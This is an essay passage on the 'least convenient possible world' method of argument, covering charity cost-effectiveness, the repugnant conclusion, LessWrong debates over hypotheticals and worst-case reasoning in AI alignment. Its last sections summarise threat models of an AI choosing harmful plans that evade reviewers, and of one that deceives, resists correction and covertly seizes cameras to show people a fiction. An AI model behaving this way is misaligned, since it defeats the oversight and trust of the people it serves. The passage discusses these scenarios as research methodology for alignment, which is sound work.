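Besides the worry about dictators, some readers objected that aid interferes with free markets. Alexander agreed that both objections were true of many charities, so Omega announces that Charity X does exactly what it claims and has no counterproductive effects. Anyone who still won't give must have another objection, perhaps that they don't owe strangers so much.

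One commenter asked what he should do if he believed that aid merely lets the population grow, so that more people suffer later. Another replied that if this was an excuse, he should say openly that he felt no duty to reduce suffering at great inconvenience to himself. The replier added that if he really believed it, he would end up spending almost all his income on condoms for poor countries.

About three years after the post appeared, another commenter wrote that the example didn't need Omega, because for any reasonable standard of proof "this world and givewell.org suffice." GiveWell looks for charities that save or improve the most lives per dollar. According to GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, it costs about $6 to provide a net that protects sleepers from malaria-carrying mosquitoes. GiveWell estimates that the money it directed to the Against Malaria Foundation for nets in 2022–2024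 saved a life for every $5,500 on average, and it calls the evidence for nets "exceptionally strong". GiveWell's *Malaria Consortium* gives a December 2023 estimate of $2,000 to $7,000 per death averted by monthly courses of preventive malaria medicine, depending on the place.

An older example from GiveWell (2021) shows why saving a life costs several thousand dollars when a net costs $5. In Guinea, $4,500 paid for about 1,000 nets, of which about 795 were in use, protecting 1,431 people. Around 12 of those people would normally die each year from all causes. Net trials suggested that this number would fall by 0.6 a year for 2.1 years, saving 1.3 lives in total. GiveWell then reduced the figure to one life because it expected other funders to move some of their money elsewhere once the nets had been paid for.

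Each step is an estimate, and some are less certain than others. GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (2024) lists several doubts about the preventive medicine. Other funders might have paid for it anyway, an observational study of large programmes found smaller effects than the randomized trials had, and drug resistance may spread. In a 2026 update, GiveWell describes the evidence for vitamin A supplements as some of its strongest, but "more complicated than it looks." Omega's guarantee involves no such uncertainty. The Guinea calculation also omits effects on politics and markets, so someone could still object on those grounds, but they would need to explain how mosquito nets cause such harm, for example by helping to keep a dictator in power.

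For most donors, though, uncertainty changes how much saving a life might cost but not the reason to give. If the true cost were twice GiveWell's estimate, saving a life would cost $11,000. Someone who would spend that much to pull a child out of a river can't explain refusing to give by saying that the estimate is uncertain.

A donor who wants something close to Omega's guarantee now has to choose a particular fund. GiveWell directed $427 million in the year to January 2026 and expects the programmes it funded to save about 86,000 lives, according to its *Metrics Report 2025*. But 71% of the money went to programmes outside its four top charities. In November 2026, GiveWell's *Help Us Respond to Enormous Global Needs* recommended a broader fund that also pays for pilots and research. GiveWell had previously suggested its Top Charities Fund to donors who wanted the most certainty, and someone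 whose only objection is that aid might not work should probably still choose it.

When the inconvenient world is roughly the actual one, the second of Alexander's permitted replies is no longer hypothetical. Unlike the friend's answer about the traveller, it has consequences the next day. A person who says "I would give nearly everything if I knew that it worked" has made a promise whose condition is now roughly met. They can keep the promise, name some other fact that their giving depends on, or admit that they never accepted the argument.

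Some people act on the argument. One reader of Astral Codex Ten donated to buy malaria nets the day he first read Singer's essay, and has given 10% of his income to global health charities ever since. Another complained that people keep calling charities corrupt even though GiveWell answers them in exhausting detail. These are only anecdotes, but the second is what Alexander would have predicted of people whose real objection was something other than corruption. GiveWell's figures can't settle whether the first reader is obliged to give more than 10%.

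### Refusing the repugnant conclusion

Alexander's later writing is a test of whether he kept to his rule. In a 2022 post, he reviewed *What We Owe the Future*, in which the philosopher William MacAskill argues that people should do much more for future generations. One chapter defends an argument that leads to what philosophers call the repugnant conclusion.

Alexander set it out with a scale of happiness on which 100 is the maximum and 0 means not caring whether one lives or dies. World A has 5 billion people at 100. World B has the same people and another 5 billion at 80, who take nothing from the first group, so B seems better than A. World C has 10 billion people, all at 95. C seems better than B because it is fairer and its average is 95 rather than 90. Repeating these two steps eventually leads to a world of a trillion people at 0.01, whose lives are barely worth living. If every step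 is an improvement, that world is better than World A.

Alexander rejected this conclusion. He proposed his own principles, under which it is neutral or slightly bad to create people who are happy but less happy than average. He said he would choose other principles if MacAskill could prove that these required seagulls to peck out Alexander's eyes. If every set of principles led to a terrible conclusion, he would "just refuse to extend things to infinity" and stay in World A.

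He didn't rely on a contingent fact, although his answer looks like the evasion he had criticised in 2009. He accepted that World B's extra people would harm nobody and still preferred World A. In a later post on Astral Codex Ten, he even rejected an objection that would have helped him, a reader's argument that the step from B to C smuggles in communism. Alexander answered that nobody in the example has earned anything or loses anything they already had, and that few people would object to the step if they didn't need to in order to win the argument. Another reader, an experienced barefoot runner, complained about MacAskill's example of a child who may one day step on a broken bottle, saying that glass left outdoors soon becomes harmless. Alexander thanked him and said that he would no longer have to be an altruist at all if someone could show that water doesn't damage fancy suits.

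His answer is closest to the first permitted reply, which rejects the whole basis of an argument. He could not say which step was wrong, but he was surer that the conclusion was bad than that all the steps were valid. When a reader pointed out that his principles would require people to stop having children, he gave up the part about below-average lives and kept his preference for World A. This met the 2009 rule, which requires only an honest position.

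The problem with this rule is that anyone can use it. A rich man could reject Singer's argument by saying that he is surer of his right to keep his savings than of any step in it. Alexander made one exception. He would follow an argument "to the ends of the earth" on questions of truth and of how to reduce suffering. The rich man may therefore reject the duty to give, but he can't use his dislike of it as a reason to doubt that the nets work.

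The end of the review is harder to reconcile with the rule. Alexander wrote that he would say yes if someone sincerely asked whether he wished the distant future well, but no if the question was the first of five steps towards the seagulls. The friend who mumbled about counterfactuals in 2009 may also have suspected a trick, but only Alexander explained where he thought the questions were leading and what he would do instead.

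### More drowning children

In 2025 Alexander returned to Singer's case in Astral Codex Ten's *More Drowning Children*, this time openly using the method of 2009. Some people say that the drowning child differs from a child in Africa because the drowning child is nearby. In response, Alexander imagined a surgeon who is operating on a patient in China through a robot when a student in the room there starts to choke. The surgeon could use the robot to save the student, but would then be late for lunch. Distance plainly doesn't excuse the surgeon. Others say that the drowning child has nobody else to turn to. Alexander added a thousand people beside the lake who have all said that they won't help, and thought that they "might as well be furniture".

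Alexander also told readers to fill any gaps in his next case "in whatever way makes the thought experiment most unsettling". In it, you inherit a cabin downstream of a vast city, and every hour another drowning child floats past. Many people feel that the owner acquires a duty by living there and could avoid it by staying away. He tested this feeling by imagining a man who offers to move the cabin out of earshot for $525, which could instead cure a distant acquaintance's sick niece. Moving the cabin saves nobody, so he concluded that people who follow this feeling are only trying to look good.

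Alexander's own answer borrowed from the philosopher John Rawls. He asked what people would agree to before birth, without knowing whether they would be rich or poor. He thought they would agree that everyone should pay a modest amount into a common fund for people in terrible situations, and that whoever was nearest should deal with emergencies. Although no such fund exists, he concluded that you should still rescue a child you come across, but that the cabin's owner need not rescue every child. He considered giving away part of your income virtuous but not obligatory.

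This answer combines the two permitted replies. Alexander rejects the basis for demanding nearly everything, because even a working agreement would require only a modest share. He accepts the basis for demanding that share, but excuses people from it because of the contingent fact that hardly anyone else is paying. He says so openly, as the rule requires.

But that excuse fits badly with his case at the lake, where a thousand people's refusal to help made no difference to what you should do. He needs some reason why other people's refusal matters at the cabin, and part of his reason is that people never meant the duty to rescue to fall so heavily on one person. A reader similarly said that people can ask more of each other in a rare emergency than in everyday life.

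An even less convenient version of the cabin case would test this. Suppose the owner could save each child by pressing a switch beside the bed. Most people would probably expect the owner to press it every time, whatever the rest of the world was doing. If Alexander agreed, the burden of saving the children would limit the duty, not other people's failure to pay. A donor who wanted to use his excuse would then have to say how much of a burden $5,500 is.

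## The rule between people: disputes on LessWrong and in AI alignment

Alexander resolved to ask himself the amended question. By 2012, LessWrong users were asking one another to stop "fighting the hypothetical", or answering a thought experiment by disputing its stipulations. People who test their own objections know why they are asking, but when somebody else asks, they have to guess how the questioner will use the answer. Much of the dispute on LessWrong was about that guess.

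### The arsonist and the salt

In *Please Don't Fight the Hypothetical*, posted on 20 April 2012, LessWrong user TimS took an example from legal education. Under the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, a person knowingly causes a death only if he is aware that his conduct is practically certain to cause it.

Bob sets fire to a house with Charlie inside, and Charlie dies. Bob believes that an arsonist who throws salt over his shoulder protects everyone in the building, and he threw the salt. TimS answers that Bob did not knowingly kill Charlie. The fire was practically certain to kill Charlie, but the definition of "knowingly" depends on what Bob was aware of, and Bob thought Charlie was safe.

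TimS thought a jury would convict Bob anyway, and would be right to unless Bob was insane or mentally deficient. But the jury would convict because it didn't believe Bob's account of his own mind, and the example stipulates that the account is true. In most real trials, it's hard to separate what a defendant believed from what a prosecutor can prove he believed. The salt example separates the two, and a student who answers by talking about the jury hasn't shown that they know which one the definition concerns. Even so, Bob still committed arson and perhaps a lesser kind of homicide.

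TimS said the same of people who answer the trolley problem by saying they would call the police. He first equated this with telling the questioner, "This topic is boring, and I'd rather discuss something else." A commenter pointed out that even if fighting the hypothetical changes the topic, it doesn't follow that people should never do it. TimS accepted this and added a note to the post saying his thesis was "Notice and Justify changing the subject," not that nobody should change it.

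The amended thesis is much weaker than the title and close to Alexander's rule. Alexander let people cite any contingent fact if they also said what they would conclude without it, and TimS let them raise any other subject if they admitted they were doing so. A lawyer could satisfy both by saying that Bob did not knowingly kill Charlie, but the law should punish him as if he had.

Other writers used the opposite slogan. Lieberman's book *Fight the Hypo* (2014) addresses trolley problems and the limits of hypotheticals, and a LessWrong post from August 2022 reversed TimS's title to *Please Do Fight the Hypothetical*.

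### Questions about things that will never happen

Some people refuse a hypothetical because the situation will never arise. A post on Econlib, an economics site, makes a good case for them. It asks where you would buy steaks if you could shop only at stores whose names start with Q. Planning for an unlikely situation takes as much effort as planning for a likely one, but the expected benefit is smaller, so most people sensibly ignore the question. The writer, who habitually asks such questions, found this awkward.

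In 2018 Chris Leong coined the term "direct application fallacy" for the assumption that a hypothetical can only teach people what to do in that exact situation. According to LessWrong's summary of the debate, Leong argued that practice exercises don't have to be realistic and that teaching would be nearly impossible if they did. Physics students, for example, learn to calculate how objects fall before they learn about air resistance. Extreme cases can also show where a rule of thumb fails.

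This answers the argument about steaks only when the question has a use like this. Students can learn what "knowing" means from Bob's salt, but nobody learns anything about shopping from the letter Q. Leong suggested that instead of calling a hypothetical unrealistic, people should ask how the speaker will connect it to reality. The speaker then has to say what the question is for, and the listener can decide whether to spend time on it.

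Sometimes the speaker won't be able to say, because the question is too vague. A commenter on *Hypothetical situations are not meant to exist*, a 2015 LessWrong post, compared many moral thought experiments to asking how much energy it would take to travel back to 1983. *What can thought-experiments do?* makes the broader claim that almost no real dilemma has a hypothetical counterpart with the same decision-theoretic properties (roughly, the features that matter to how one should choose). If this is right, it supports Wilson's doubts about applying verdicts from thought experiments to real cases, but it doesn't affect exercises like Bob's, which only test whether someone understands a definition.

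### Traps and loaded questions

In the comments on *Please Don't Fight the Hypothetical*, one person said that people are good at fighting hypotheticals because the questioner usually wants an answer to use against them. Another said that when someone resisted his hypotheticals, he told them that they seemed not to trust his motives, that this was fair, and that they could return to the subject once he had earned their trust. Asked how well this worked, he said "poorly", but still better than anything else he had tried, except not asking hypothetical questions of people who distrusted him.

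Their distrust is sometimes justified. A third commenter gave the example "what if having a gun was the only way to kill Hitler?" Someone who asks this probably wants agreement about Hitler in order to apply it to ordinary gun laws. The listener can avoid the trap without fighting the stipulation by saying that they would want the gun in that case, but that this doesn't settle what the law should be. Another commenter similarly recommended picking the obvious option, then asking what it has to do with the original point.

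A questioner can also slant the answer through the details of the story. *On Thought Experiments*, a post on the blog Thing of Things, argues that the ticking bomb case arouses fear and a desire for revenge on terrorists, and that its plot is so familiar from action films that people may answer as they think the hero would.

Accepting a stipulation concedes more when it contains the disputed claim. The philosopher David Chalmers asks people to imagine a zombie, a creature physically identical to a human being but with no conscious experience. If such a creature is possible, consciousness is something beyond the physical facts. Someone who thinks consciousness is entirely physical would therefore lose the argument by accepting that zombies are possible. One of TimS's critics used this example to show that people should sometimes challenge the premises. Alexander's rule allows this, because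 it lets people reject the entire basis of the argument.

Another commenter's example is different, though it looks similar. He believed that rights and liberty are valuable only for their consequences. Someone asked him whether a society would be good if a few people held all the power but caused no injustice and violated nobody's rights. He refused the premise, saying that concentrated power has bad consequences. That may well be true, but he could have answered the question without giving up his theory. Under that theory, such a society might be good if it could exist, and rights matter because it can't. Because he refused, his opponent could still suspect that he valued liberty for its own sake.

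Repairing a thought experiment to meet one objection after another can also make it inconsistent. Phil Goetz described this risk in *A note on hypotheticals* (2009), using the example of John Searle, the philosopher who argues that a computer can't understand language merely by running a program. In Goetz's account, each challenger picks out one error in Searle's reasoning, and Searle gets around it by relying on a different error, which the next challenger then attacks. Goetz proposed reading all the replies together to check that they define terms the same way and agree on what is an assumption and what is a conclusion. The same check would work on the repaired versions of the transplant case. A questioner can't answer one person by stipulating that the killing stays secret, and then tell the next that the patients all consented to a public lottery.

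### An Omega that punishes every theory

A commenter on *Please Don't Fight the Hypothetical* wrote that if "possible" is defined broadly enough, Alexander's least convenient possible world is maximally inconvenient for every view. Any way of learning from evidence will fail in a sufficiently perverse universe. Any decision theory (a general rule for choosing between options) will fail against an Omega that punishes people for using that theory.

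Suppose Omega fines everyone who follows theory T and pays everyone else $1,000. The followers of T do badly, but so would the followers of any other theory Omega had picked. Their losses are therefore no evidence against T. Newcomb's problem is fairer, because Omega treats two people who make the same choice the same way, even if their reasons differ.

The commenter still thought people should usually answer hypotheticals, and only wanted them to remember that there could be exceptions. Alexander's own examples are not exceptions, because his Omega removes only the particular excuse somebody has offered, and they can still refuse for another reason. If Omega is instead designed to make a view fail, the person who holds that view has no possible reply, so the hypothetical reveals nothing about why they hold it.

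A questioner can also be hostile in a milder way, by treating inconsistent answers with contempt. One reader noted that many apparently irrational answers come from reflexes that work well in ordinary life. People have many chances a day to kill someone, so it makes sense for them to demand more evidence before a harmful act than before a harmful omission. He was willing to answer a questioner who was curious about the inconsistency, but not one who was contemptuous of it. That is a reasonable condition for answering someone else's question, but it doesn't apply when people question themselves.

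### Asking the intended question

The most practical suggestion in the comments on *Please Don't Fight the Hypothetical* was to state the point of the question. In the prisoner's dilemma, the police separately offer two suspects a deal, and each suspect's sentence depends on what both of them do. If the questioner asks "What do you do?", someone may answer that they would try to escape. They can't give that answer if the questioner asks which of the offered choices minimizes expected jail time. In the Monty Hall problem, the questioner can ask whether switching doors improves the chance of winning the car, which makes it irrelevant whether someone would prefer one of the goats behind the other doors. The commenter who suggested this added that less personal questions are also less likely to seem like traps.

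He admitted that the method works less well for moral questions. Asking which choice in the trolley problem maximizes utility would defeat the purpose, which is to find out whether people think they should maximize it. The questioner can at least ask people whether they would pull the lever or not. Another commenter said that "What would you do?" could be asking either what he would actually do or which choice he endorsed. Faced with a real trolley, he would probably dither until it was too late, but he endorsed killing the smaller group.

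Alexander's friend might have done better with a question of this kind, such as "Is it wrong to kill one person to save ten, leaving aside whether it would work?" Answering it requires the moral judgment directly, and nobody has to imagine a world in which all tissue matches.

### Worst-case assumptions in AI alignment

Alexander's phrase seems to be rare in writing about AI alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that do what people want. In one LessWrong exchange, a commenter asked whether the least convenient world was one where a friendly AI is impossible. Someone replied that people in that world would have to give up on alignment and fall back on weaker safety measures.

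Alignment researchers also negotiate stipulations without using the phrase. In another LessWrong discussion, a participant asked an optimist to imagine a lab trying to align a powerful system on a competitive timetable. The participant was willing to freeze rival labs for about six months, but was inclined to forbid the lab from using AI models for alignment research because the optimist thought so highly of existing methods. The ban resembles ruling out the lottery in the transplant case. If the optimist expects AI models to do much of the research, the ban removes the optimist's actual answer, not just an excuse for avoiding the question.

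Researchers more often make worst-case assumptions, supposing that some part of a problem goes as badly as it can. The method is similar but has a separate origin. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), the alignment researcher Buck Shlegeris connected worst-case assumptions with Yudkowsky's advocacy of a "security mindset", the outlook of someone who has to defend a system against attackers. Shlegeris thought that people confused several reasons for making such assumptions, and he had just noticed himself doing this.

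One reason is that an adversary may be searching for the worst case. Suppose an AI can choose among a million plans, of which a thousand would be disastrous in ways that human reviewers would miss. If it chose at random, the risk would be one in a thousand, and a safeguard that blocked 900 of the bad plans would cut it to one in ten thousand. But an AI that was trying to do harm and could find the bad plans would use one of the remaining hundred. Shlegeris therefore rejected the argument that only a small share of an AI's possible actions would be devastating, so things will probably be fine.

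A second reason is that most of the possible outcomes may be bad even if nobody is looking for bad ones. Developers train a neural network by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network to reduce its errors. This process isn't designed to produce a dangerous model, but it may do so if most of the models it could find are dangerous. If half of those models were aligned, Shlegeris wrote, humanity would have a 50% chance of surviving. Dangerous models that could pass through training therefore matter only in proportion to how common they are. His own mistake had been to confuse this case with that of a dangerous model that already exists, which will look for whatever gaps remain.

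*Counting arguments and AI*, a more recent critique, criticizes reasoning from the number of possibilities alone. It points out that one such argument would also rule out a phone's autocorrect, which works without checking all of its many possible outputs. It also discusses a 2025 book's claim that anyone who builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques will kill everyone.

The autocorrect comparison does show that counting possible models is not very informative on its own, since training doesn't pick one at random. But people notice when autocorrect gets a word wrong. They might not notice a model that behaved well in training in order to do something else later, so the success of autocorrect is weak evidence that training would avoid such models. Shlegeris himself advised people in this kind of disagreement to argue about what the distribution looks like.

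### Working on a case without expecting it

Shlegeris's other main reasons don't depend on believing that things will go badly. Cryptographers design private communication on the assumption that an eavesdropper reads every message. They know that usually nobody is listening, but a method that works against a constant eavesdropper also works in every easier case. Some alignment researchers likewise develop training methods on the assumption that they have no tools for reading a model's internal workings. They expect to have some, but they want an alternative that doesn't rely on them.

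The last of these reasons is to put effort where it changes the outcome most. Shlegeris supposed that the chance of success is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve, of the gap *g* between progress on alignment and the difficulty of the problem: 1/(1 + e^(−*g*)). If *p* is the risk of catastrophe, each small unit of progress lowers it by about *p*(1 − *p*), the slope of the curve.

| Risk of catastrophe | Slope, *p*(1 − *p*) | Fall in risk from 0.1 units of progress |
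|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 0.01 | 0.1 percentage points |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.9 percentage points |
| 50% | 0.25 | 2.5 percentage points |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.9 percentage points |
| 99% | about 0.01 | 0.1 percentage points |

The same amount of progress is about 25 times as useful when the risk of catastrophe is 50% as when it is 1%. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 90% chance that alignment is easy, with a 1% risk of catastrophe, and a 10% chance that it is hard, with a 50% risk. Her overall estimate of the risk is only 5.9%, but a project that helps only if alignment is hard is worth 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 per unit of progress, while one that helps only if it is easy is worth 0.9 × 0.0099, or about 0.009. She should therefore choose the project that helps if alignment is hard, even though she thinks it is probably easy.

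This argument assumes that both projects would make equal progress, and the curve is a guess. It also doesn't favor planning for the worst case, because extra progress does as little good at a risk of 99% as at 1%. Someone who expects catastrophe should therefore aim at worlds that are better than they expect. It may be best to test an objection in the least convenient world but to choose a career with a more convenient one in mind.

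Shlegeris added two smaller reasons. The first is that many unlikely failures can add up. A hundred independent failures with a 1% chance each would give a 63% chance of at least one. The second is that people tend to be too optimistic about their plans. *Optimistic assumptions longterm planning and cope*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a puzzle exercise whose participants had plenty of time to think. They had predicted that something would surprise them, and were still surprised by how strange their errors were. Unlike alignment, a puzzle is guaranteed to have a solution.

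Mary Phuong, who had commented on a draft, suggested separating reasons to believe that things will go badly from reasons to focus on the worlds where they do. The adversary and the mostly bad set of outcomes belong to the first group, and the eavesdropper and the slope to the second. A later reviewer on LessWrong complained that Shlegeris mostly listed what to say to a sceptic and didn't explain any deep differences. Another said they hadn't known they were confused until they read the post.

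The list of replies is still useful in arguments between people. If someone calls a scenario far-fetched, a researcher who believes in it has to defend its probability, but one who has only chosen to work on it can agree and carry on.

Sceptics about alignment risk can be just as explicit. *Senses of alignment by default* sorts their positions, two of which match Alexander's permitted replies. Some people, apparently including the psychologist Steven Pinker, reject the basis of the argument, since they think fears of misalignment are largely unfounded even if AI becomes as capable as humans. Others accept that misalignment is possible but expect commercial pressure to keep dangerous systems off the market. Their view depends on a contingent fact, so they should say what they would conclude if a system could deceive its customers well enough that the pressure never arose.

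### Christiano's failure stories

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, based his research method on the worst case. In *My research methodology* (2021), he called an AI "egregiously misaligned" if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He wanted a training method that developers could use without falling behind their competitors, and for which he could tell no plausible story that ended in such an AI. He alternated between thinking of a method and thinking of a story in which it fails, and he rejected a method if he found even one plausible story.

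Christiano's simplest example is an AI that predicts what its cameras will show after each possible plan. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plans that they would rate highly. In the failure story, the AI understands the world better than the people do and finds a plan to covertly gather resources, take over the cameras and show people a fiction more attractive than any real future. Christiano thought something like this was likely eventually but far from certain, though for his purposes it only had to be possible.

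He then considered giving the people AI assistants to point out consequences they had missed, and found a story in which the assistants can't find out what the AI knows about events off camera. He next proposed having the AI search for a model of the world that people can understand. He imagined a case where this fails because the AI represents everything as atoms and never learns how atoms relate to anything people care about. That story turned out to be impossible, because a computer can't run a detailed physical simulation that includes itself. He repaired it by supposing only that the AI thinks in terms that are simpler than human concepts or alien to them, and the original problem came back.

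Christiano treated his own proposals as Alexander had treated his friend's objection, but he limited how inconvenient the world could become by rejecting stories that contradicted themselves or anything he knew about the world. If every method still failed, he looked for an assumption about the world that would make alignment possible, and stated it. If he could find none, he hoped to explain why alignment might be impossible, which he would have counted as another kind of success.

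Some readers objected that real neural networks don't learn anything as simple as the models in Christiano's stories. He answered that a technique that fails for simple reasoning is unlikely to work for complicated reasoning. Others thought that any method must fail under some conditions. Christiano put the chance of finding one that passed his test at 25–50%, based on what he called "a soup of optimistic intuitions", and admitted that feasibility was among his biggest concerns. He also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was coming, so he wanted experimental work to continue alongside the theory.

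Christiano's approach is fast because a researcher can often invent a failure in less time than it takes to train a model and study it. Its disadvantage is that a single plausible failure, however unlikely, rules out an alignment method. That is a sensible way to look for a general solution, but it can't help a developer choose among imperfect methods now, since all three that he worked through failed.
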